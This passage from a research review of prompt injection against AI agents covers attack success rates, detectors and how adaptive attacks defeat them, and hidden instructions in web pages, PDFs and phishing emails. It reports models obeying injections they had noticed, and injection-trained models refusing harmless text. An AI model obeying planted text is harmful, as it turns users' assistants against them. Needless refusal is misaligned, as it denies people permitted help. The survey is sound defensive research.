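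Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. On the other hand, an attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of the attack. When harmful actions alone were counted, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

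The most successful strategy was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about such text. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, modestly above the overall rate of 3.2%. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to models that reason before they act.

A model's resistance also depended on which model an attack had originally beaten. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In the same replay, 16% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Further rounds of the competition ran up to August 2026, according to the *Beam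 Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a public bug bounty on injection attacks against production agents.

More recent figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and The Decoder, a technology site, reports the card's main prompt injection results in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6 give figures for earlier models.

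| Model | Setting and safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no added safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% | VentureBeat |
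| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not comparable | 0% | The Decoder |

Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical interface, most attackers with 200 tries would have succeeded, even with safeguards.

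Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 are not independent. If each try had a separate 4.7% chance of working, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% of the time within 100, but the reported figures are 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably almost never work in some scenarios and work within a few tries in others. The competition results also suggest this, since participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios despite about 12,000 attempts.

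Claude Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 trials is impressive, especially as OpenAI had conceded the previous December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. But if the trials were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An assistant that reads thousands of pages a day would need a much lower rate if many of those pages contained attacks. Anthropic has since released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, which its September *System Card* (2026) covers, so the Opus 5 figures no longer describe the company's newest system.

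### What the tests cover

All these rates depend on which attacks the testers chose. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues used their nine properties to audit nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and the one drawn from Gray Swan's competition. Most concentrate on visible, directly readable orders that sit in one piece of text, have no condition attached and don't try to change the agent's memory or settings. Hidden or conditional orders appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them.

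LLMail-Inject is a large but narrow benchmark. Its 208,095 distinct prompts all belong to four scenarios in which the attacker wants the assistant to send an email.

The audit also checked which properties occur together. The nine properties form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. Of these, 19 (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of these gaps are combinations of two less common values, of which 15 out of 36 (42%) are missing. This standard is lenient, because a combination counts as covered if it occurs in a single benchmark, and the audit didn't check combinations of three or more properties.

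A good result on the common profile is therefore mostly evidence of how a model handles visible instructions in plain language. Because these benchmarks also include disguised instructions, their overall rates don't measure resistance to open instructions alone.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo attacks. Meta SecAlign resisted all 40 originals, but the rewritten versions succeeded against it as often as against GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence. On this small sample, Meta SecAlign's specialised training gave it no advantage over a newer general model against the rewritten attacks.

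*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar difference in regulatory compliance documents that models write. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time. The average success rate across all kinds of attack was 10.7%, so some other kind must have worked far more often. The figures for GPT-4o, an older model, include attacks meant to falsify the document's contents. It resisted none of those attacks, but it resisted 70% of the override attacks.

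## Detectors for injected instructions and what they miss

Because even the best models still obey some planted orders, many developers put a detector between the retrieved document and the main model, and either block flagged documents or send them to a person. No detector measures the presence of an order directly. Each relies on something that tends to accompany one, such as wording common in past attacks or a shift in the model's attention, and it fails when the two come apart. (Software can also scan for invisible text, but that finds concealment, whether or not there is an order.)

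### Text classifiers

The most widely used detectors are small language models trained on texts labelled harmless or malicious. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters, and the security company Protect AI publishes a similar model. Each takes a text and outputs the probability that it is an attack. These classifiers need only the text, so they can screen input to any main model.

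Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a training penalty that discourages the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely, and a tokenizer modified to resist attacks that break words into unusual fragments. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the classifier doesn't detect jailbreaks or handle languages other than English.

Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one, but each extra scan adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a harmless 20-segment report has an 18% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

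### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test detects injected instructions by checking whether a language model follows them. The software asks a separate model to repeat a random string and ignore the text after it, which is the retrieved document. If the string is missing from the output, the document probably contained an instruction that the model followed instead. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this to be the most effective detector at the time.

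Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved the known-answer test by making the separate test model easier to hijack. They repeatedly optimised planted text to pass the test and still control the main model, then retrained the test model to fail whenever it received such text. Across seven kinds of task, DataSentinel raised one false alarm on 700 harmless texts and missed at most 7% of attacks of any existing type. The ordinary known-answer test flagged up to 10% of harmless texts on a given task and missed up to 21% of attacks. In the same comparison, an earlier version of Prompt Guard missed no attacks but flagged between 60% and 100% of harmless texts.

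A known-answer test detects an injection only if the planted text stops the model from repeating the key. In one case, the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and DataSentinel missed 87% of the attacks adapted to evade it. An attacker in that position can use data that leads the model to the wrong answer, without including any instructions. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also found a structural weakness in known-answer tests that more training doesn't easily fix.

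### A language model as judge

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. This needs no labelled attacks, but how the software reads the answer matters a lot. In the DataSentinel comparison, a model that answered yes or no flagged at least 89% of the harmless texts for every task. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) instead compared the probabilities that the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. With a threshold set on the result, the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. The studies used different texts, so the size of the difference means little, but a score with an adjustable threshold is clearly more useful than a yes or no.

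A judge can follow instructions in the text it is checking. When Biswas added a message aimed at the judge to about 210 malicious texts, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. Two text classifiers caught more of the attacks after the same change, apparently because the message added more of the wording they respond to.

Judges and known-answer tests both require an extra model call for each text. On the hardware that Liu, Jia and colleagues used, a check took about 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

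### Attention and internal activations

Other detectors use the main model's internal activity. When a model processes a token, components called attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes. Attention Tracker (2025) uses heads whose weight tends to shift from the user's instruction to an injected one. Its attack score rises as the weight on the user's instruction falls. Planted criteria contain no commands and may or may not cause the same shift.

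Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared it with four methods that use the model's internal vectors:

- PIShield applies a classifier to the vector at the last token of the prompt, after training on clean and injected prompts.
- An exposure probe uses the model's state just before it answers to estimate whether it has encountered an injection.
- A role probe, adapted from the classifiers of Ye and colleagues, measures how far the untrusted text resembles a system message.
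- The J-lens translates internal vectors into words that the model might be about to produce, and a classifier then looks for words related to attacks.

All five require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. This study's version of the J-lens also used the start of the model's response, so it couldn't block an attack before the model began to answer.

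For each of two open models, the researchers used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, and grouped the attacks by whether the model followed them. The table gives each method's AUROC (0.5 is guessing) for distinguishing the attacks from harmless text.

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B, obeyed | Qwen3.6-35B, resisted | Gemma-4-26B, obeyed | Gemma-4-26B, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
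| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blunt order produces a strong sign of an attack inside the model but is also easy for the model to reject. Successful attacks matter most to an operator, and Attention Tracker did best on these, probably because a model has to draw on the planted text to obey it.

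A model can detect an injection internally without resisting it. The paper cites Dong and colleagues, who studied 634 cases in which an exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 47% of them, the model explicitly mentioned the risk but still took an action that didn't guard against it.

The results in the table are promising but preliminary. Every prompt had the same clearly marked boundary between task and external content, which real systems often lack. The researchers also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions built from a common recipe, which make up 234 of the 569 attacks that Gemma obeyed. A method could score well on these partly by responding to their shared wording. For Qwen, replacements made up only 53 of 800 attacks, so Attention Tracker's AUROC of 0.949 on that model is more convincing. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, so even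 this score doesn't show how many attacks the method would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Three classifiers on unfamiliar text

An operator has to choose a detector's threshold before knowing what attacks will arrive. *Confidently Wrong* reproduces this situation with Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for every other test. Each threshold therefore depended on about four prompts, which is a small number but perhaps not unusual in practice.

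The study calls its five test sets "shifts", although the thresholds came from the first, which contains direct injections that arrive as standalone prompts. The second and third sets place an instruction at the end of a document. In one, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation, and in the other it changes the model's behaviour without adding harmful content, for instance by making it answer in another language. The fourth set contains jailbreaks, and the fifth contains only harmless prompts with words common in attacks. The study also tested the judge on these sets.

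| Test | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Documents with scam or misinformation orders missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Documents with behaviour-changing orders missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
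| Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

The three classifiers' miss rates range from 1% to 97%. All of them did well on jailbreaks, including Protect AI's, despite the warning on its model card. But they missed more than half of the direct injections, even on the set used to choose their thresholds.

This looks hard to reconcile with Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which lists 97.5% recall (the share of attacks caught) at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure probably refers to jailbreaks, because the same list includes a score for detecting jailbreaks in English, and Biswas also found that the model caught 99% of jailbreaks. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 47% of direct injections. A buyer who relied on the published figure would greatly overestimate the model's protection against injected instructions.

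A better threshold wouldn't have helped the classifiers much. When Biswas reset each one to flag 1% of the harmless documents, Protect AI's classifier missed 99% of the behaviour-changing orders, the larger Prompt Guard missed 96%, and the smaller one missed them all. Protect AI's classifier had an AUROC of 0.42 on these orders, which is worse than guessing. The judge's AUROC was 0.91, and it flagged almost no harmless documents, so an operator could lower its threshold to catch more attacks.

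On two small open models with no other defence, 41% and 43% of the injected instructions worked, and those the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. Protect AI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard missed between 53% and 68% of the instructions that worked.

The exact rates warrant caution because all the attacked documents came from one benchmark, with 60 scam or misinformation instructions and 150 behaviour-changing ones. The documents had a median length of only 19 tokens, so they poorly represent reports or web pages. The study also left out injected instructions for innocuous tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to ignore them. But a user who never asked for a book recommendation has still received a manipulated answer, so detectors may miss more manipulation than the table shows.

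### How low the scores of missed attacks are

*Confidently Wrong* also measures how harmless the missed attacks looked to each detector. If *t* is the threshold and *M* is the set of attacks that score below it, the severity *S* is

$$S=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and a detector gives three missed attacks probabilities of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010. Their severity is the average of one minus each probability, or 0.995. Wherever there were at least ten misses, the three classifiers had severities between 0.990 and 0.999, and the judge's severity was 1.000 on every set of attacks. So the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless.

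A high severity score *S* is less dramatic than it sounds, because every missed attack has a probability below the threshold *t*, so *S* always exceeds 1 − *t*. The larger Prompt Guard had a threshold of 0.004, so its severity had to be above 0.996 whatever it missed. Biswas acknowledges this and reports a better check. The average probability for missed attacks was between 0.001 and 0.007, which is 2 to 30 times below the relevant threshold. An operator who sent only borderline cases to a person would therefore recover few of the missed attacks. With thresholds this low, *S* adds little to that useful finding.

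The study makes a stronger case against standard calibration measures. Calibration error measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the actual share of attacks among texts with similar scores. In the test of scam and misinformation orders, the larger Prompt Guard's error was only 0.062, which looks good, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts in that test were attacks, so a detector that gave every text a probability of zero would have had an error of 0.072.

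### Harmful wording or the presence of an order

To find out what the classifiers respond to, Biswas independently varied whether the planted instructions had harmful or harmless wording and whether they appeared alone or inside a document. A detector that recognised indirect injection should score an instruction higher inside a document than on its own, whatever its wording.

The larger Prompt Guard responded mainly to wording. Its average score for harmful instructions was 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside a document, while for harmless-sounding instructions it was 0.001 and 0.005. Protect AI's classifier gave harmless-sounding instructions an average of 0.523 alone but only 0.070 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length didn't lower the score, so length didn't cause the drop.

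The paper concludes that the detectors respond more to harmful content than to the presence of an order. That describes Prompt Guard well but fits Protect AI's classifier less well, which scored harmful orders lower than harmless-sounding ones when they stood alone (0.226 against 0.523) and scored the two about the same inside documents. Its main weakness seems to be that ordinary surrounding text makes an order look ordinary too. Both classifiers are poorly suited to retrieved documents, where orders are surrounded by ordinary text and the requested actions often sound harmless.

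### When almost every document is harmless

Even a detector much better than these would struggle with a large collection. Suppose an operator scans a million documents, 100 of which contain injections, with a detector that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 90 attacks and flags 1% of the other 999,900 documents, which is 9,999. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. In general, if π is the share of documents with injections, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

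$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real. Tests on a few hundred harmless texts, including the DataSentinel and *Confidently Wrong* tests, are far too small to show a rate that low.

Benchmarks hide this problem because about half their examples are often attacks. Many report F₁, which combines precision and recall:

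$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The detector in the example would have an F₁ of 0.94 on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, but only about 0.02 on the million documents.

A 1% false-positive rate is also lower than that of some whole systems. The system in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combined a classifier for user input with a ranking of instructions and a check on the chatbot's output. It cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. At that rate, a million documents would produce about 48,000 false alarms, too many for a company that wants people to check every alarm, though the rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that occasionally refuses a question.

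### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Detectors' false alarms fall mostly on harmless texts that resemble attacks, a problem known as over-defence. They therefore mostly affect people who write about security or give instructions for a living. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They selected 872 by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 to be difficult. Their best classifier had an F₁ of 0.988 on ordinary test data, yet it blocked 31% of the prompts from public collections and 48% of the difficult ones.

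Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained, and no threshold gave any of them an F₁ of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the prompts from public collections. In one training run of the best classifier, about a third of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, far from the boundary. When they added similar harmless examples to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts written to be difficult but remained common on those from public collections. A detector can apparently learn to recognize one author's harmless examples without learning to recognize harmless text in general.

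Prompt Guard 2 blocked only 15% of the 1,472 prompts, but it also caught just 37% of the attacks in the main test. Low false-alarm rates are similarly hard to interpret in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tested general safety filters on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. One filter, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while two others flagged none. Those two may not check for injections, since general safety filters have a broader purpose.

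Training can also teach a detector to treat the source of a text as a sign of an attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained Prompt Guard 2 further on attacks placed in texts from several sources. With more training, the model caught more attacks in Wikipedia text, but its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47% because it had learned to associate Wikipedia text itself with attacks. The false-positive rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%, and the overall F₁ improved slightly, so a developer who looked only at F₁ would have chosen the version that wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless Wikipedia texts.

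Models trained to resist injection, such as those that use StruQ and SecAlign, also refuse harmless text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested them on 61 harmless texts containing words like "ignore" and "override". StruQ models refused about 70% of them, including instructions to override a default timeout setting. SecAlign models refused at most 7% of such texts on ordinary subjects, but between 45% and 65% when the subject was security.

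Position has an even larger effect. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while the original model refused the second 4% of the time. They attribute this to narrow patterns in the training attacks, such as coming late in the prompt, which let a model do well in training by refusing whatever comes last. That habit may account for part of the resistance these models show on standard tests.

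### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all the miss rates above come from fixed collections of attacks, but a determined attacker changes the text until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search adapted to each defence and a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 under adaptive attack.

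Detectors did no better than the other defenses against adaptive attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, another text classifier. Spotlighting allowed as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign allowed 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones.

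DataSentinel's designers trained it against adaptive attacks. In their own tests it missed at most 6% of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case they tried, and the main model then performed the attacker's task about as well as it would have with no defence. Training against one adaptive attack evidently gave little protection against a different one.

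These test conditions favored the attacker. The automated search against detectors received the detector's score after each attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who sends a single email to a company usually gets no such feedback. But anyone can download Prompt Guard or Protect AI's classifier, so it would be unwise to assume that attackers don't know how a detector will score their text.

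Chen and colleagues later found that adaptive attacks succeeded 8% of the time, but their automated search had at most five attempts per task. This lower rate doesn't refute the earlier results, because an attacker with more attempts might do much better.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as part of a defence, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. That seems fair for open instructions copied from known attacks. But a low miss rate on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a detector will catch an instruction written to evade it.

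## Instructions concealed from human readers

A scanner for concealed instructions can often compare the text the model receives with the text a person can see, so it doesn't have to rely on wording the way a text classifier does.

### Two versions of one document

A browser uses a web page's source code to work out the size, colour and position of the text, then displays the page for a person to read. Many assistants instead use software that extracts the text directly from the source and passes it to the model. This can include text that the browser would have displayed in white on white or not at all.

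PDFs have the same weakness. Howard (2026) explains in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* that a PDF can contain both instructions for drawing a page and separate text for software to extract. This text lets people search the document, copy passages and use screen readers, but it need not match the visible page.

In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put simple sums into PDFs and added an instruction to skip the question and give a particular answer. The instruction was in black text in one version and white in another. Without the instruction, GPT-4o correctly answered "True" to the statement 1 + 2 = 3. When instructed to answer "False", it did so whether the text was black or white. When the researchers showed models screenshots of two of the PDFs, none could see the white text. The test used four short question sheets and models from 2024 and 2025, so it gives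 no useful failure rate for current systems, but it does show that the colour made no difference once software had extracted the text.

### Places of concealment

Published attacks use a handful of hiding places:

- **Invisible styling** keeps text in the page but makes it tiny, gives it the colour of the background, moves it off the screen or puts something on top of it.
- **Comments and metadata** are parts of a file that a browser doesn't draw. Metadata includes descriptions for search engines and the headers that a web server sends ahead of a page.
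- **Non-printing characters** take up no visible space. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many of them, and some correspond to ordinary letters, so a model may be able to read a sentence made of them.
- **Encoded text** may be on full display, as in the mail-filter example, but a person can't read it.

Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports research by the security company Barracuda, which found that comments, invisible styling, encoded data and non-printing characters were all common in phishing emails. Non-printing characters are also an established way to hide things from conventional security software. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers their use in files and scripts.

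### How common hidden orders are on the web

The most thorough count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also searched for servers that Common Crawl misses using Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

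The researchers searched a billion pages for phrases because running a language model on them would have cost too much. They collected known attack wordings, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and substituted other verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 phrases. The search returned 31,206 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection, sorting some of the matches in groups of near-identical cases. About half of the matches remained, leaving 15,387 instructions to AI systems.

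| Where the instruction was | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Page text, hidden by styling | 2,703 | 18% |
| Page text, visible | 236 | 2% |
| Page text, gone or unreachable when checked | 1,669 | 11% |

About 70% of the instructions were in "non-rendered HTML" (the first four rows of the table), but nearly three-quarters of these were in server headers, which aren't part of a page's HTML. Comments, metadata and structured data account for only 19% of all the instructions. Software that extracts a page's text normally discards the headers, so about half of all the instructions were probably in a place that most assistants never read. The researchers also accepted every match in a header as genuine without inspecting it, though harmless headers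 rarely contain such phrases.

They loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026 to check the page text, by which time a third of these instructions had disappeared. Of the 2,939 they could still classify, 92% were hidden. That figure is probably a little high, because text counted as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. This is the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for normal text, and most people can read a mid-grey on white that falls just short of it. Low contrast was also the most common form of hiding in the study. But many instructions combined several methods, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for text that is tiny, faint and covered by something else.

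In Common Crawl, the search found hidden or visible instructions on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) from 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). The instructions from Censys and Shodan can't be used to estimate prevalence because the researchers queried those services for matching pages. Across the full dataset, 54 templates covered 95% of all cases. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, which suggests that people were copying a server configuration from one another.

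So far, hidden instructions on the web seem to be mainly a protest against automated data collection, and most were not written to defraud anyone. Site operators themselves had planted about four-fifths of them. The most common purpose, with 8,894 instructions, was to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense. There were 4,093 objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 attempts to expose automated visitors. There were 1,521 attempts to promote a product, page or person, but only 13 to extract secrets. An instruction could count towards more than one purpose.

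Some hidden instructions serve criminal purposes. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

The search method limits what these figures can show. A phrase search finds only text that reads as an order and uses one of the expected wordings. It misses most orders in other languages, in encoded text or in non-printing characters, and it can't find a false fact or a false criterion. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions were direct attempts to replace the model's task, and contrast this with subtle persuasion. But nearly all of that result follows from the choice of phrases, because a search for "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find direct attempts to replace the task. The researchers acknowledge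 that their count is a lower bound for explicit orders in text, and it doesn't measure how common subtler manipulation is.

Google (2026) scanned several editions of the same archive and published its results in April. Google also began with a phrase search, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the surrounding document, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers or blog posts about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to promote a business, efforts to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. One site had text meant to send AI readers to a page that never finished loading.

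Both studies found that the typical hidden instruction on the web was crude. Google also reported that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, which makes it weak evidence of a trend.

### How often the hidden orders worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the instructions they had found. They randomly chose 100 different instructions, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

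| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as drawn | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that markup lets a model tell when a sentence is in a comment or in text styled to be invisible. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the hidden instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

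Some of the difference comes from models that failed because the input was too long. Excluding those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The plain-text figure may understate the danger, since removing the markup usually removes comments and headers too. Some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model in that form, and the success rate among those that did would be higher.

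Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed 0.6% across all four forms. One would expect such low rates, since the orders were crude and the models were trained to ignore them. The test covered only summaries, so it can't show what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

### Hidden text in emails and manuscripts

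Hidden instructions in email are more often criminal. In September 2025, an attacker sent a fake Booking.com invoice containing a large block of hidden text. Part of that text was an instruction for any language model to classify the email as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. The attack is nearly identical to the earlier example of a spammer who hides an instruction to a mail filter.

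Almost all the injection attacks that the email security company Sublime Security sees are attempts to get a message classified as harmless, according to Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" only for text meant to mislead a security system and calls an order to an email assistant "direct", although most researchers would call both indirect.

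Some of these emails contain no instructions. Sublime Security describes a phishing email in which the attacker added hidden text from a genuine newsletter, apparently to make the whole message look harmless to a classifier. This is concealed content that shifts reasoning, so a search for instructions would miss it, but removing all hidden text would eliminate it.

In October 2026, the company found a campaign aimed at AI assistants that can take actions, described in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, used ordinary fraud tactics aimed at people. They contained invoices for around $88,000 from what appeared to be a cybersecurity firm and posed as messages from the recipient's own chief executive or co-founder, with a made-up email thread and a discount that was about to expire.

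The emails also contained an instruction to forward the message and its attachment to an address that looked like the company's accounts department. The attackers hid this instruction by writing it in non-printing characters and styling the text to be invisible. If an assistant had obeyed, the accounts staff would have received a fraudulent invoice from a colleague's mailbox, bringing it closer to payment.

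When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent gives no case of an assistant that forwarded the invoice. The campaign is good evidence that criminals now write hidden text for email assistants, but it doesn't show that the technique works.

Barracuda's research describes a similar combination in one email, which contained a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text meant to make an AI summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. If the recipient overlooked the email, the summary might still persuade them to open it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

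In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 papers on a public preprint server with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. These could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot, which many conferences forbid. Organisers can use the same method to catch reviewers who break this rule, by hiding an instruction in the PDFs they send out that tells a chatbot to include a telltale phrase in its review.

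### A hidden question on a maths quiz

Howard's test is a harder case because the hidden text was harmless. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same, with five questions and an optional challenge. The second version had extra text that only software could extract. It included a line from *The Shining*, a sixth algebra problem, and requests for the AI system to identify itself and produce a cryptographic signature.

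Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the printed problems on the ordinary quiz. With the altered version, neither carried out the signing request, reproduced the line from the film or visibly answered the question about its identity, but both solved the hidden sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex solved it after stating that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

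It is debatable whether this was a failure. The user had asked for answers to the whole quiz, and a sixth question in the file could reasonably count as part of it. The teacher might have hidden the question through a formatting mistake. Both assistants also disclosed what they had found, which is much better than adding an answer without comment.

Howard is concerned that the document changed how much work the assistants believed they had to do. That concern seems right, and it becomes more serious as assistants can do more. An assistant that paid a hidden sixth item on an invoice "for completeness" would have made the same judgement with real money. In both cases, it would be better to complete the visible part and ask the user about the rest.

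Howard ran each version once per assistant, so the test can't show how often this happens. But it fits other evidence that noticing an injection doesn't always keep a model from following it. The summaries that Khodayari and colleagues collected include six cases in which a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning the user about it and then switching to German.

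### Removing, normalising and comparing

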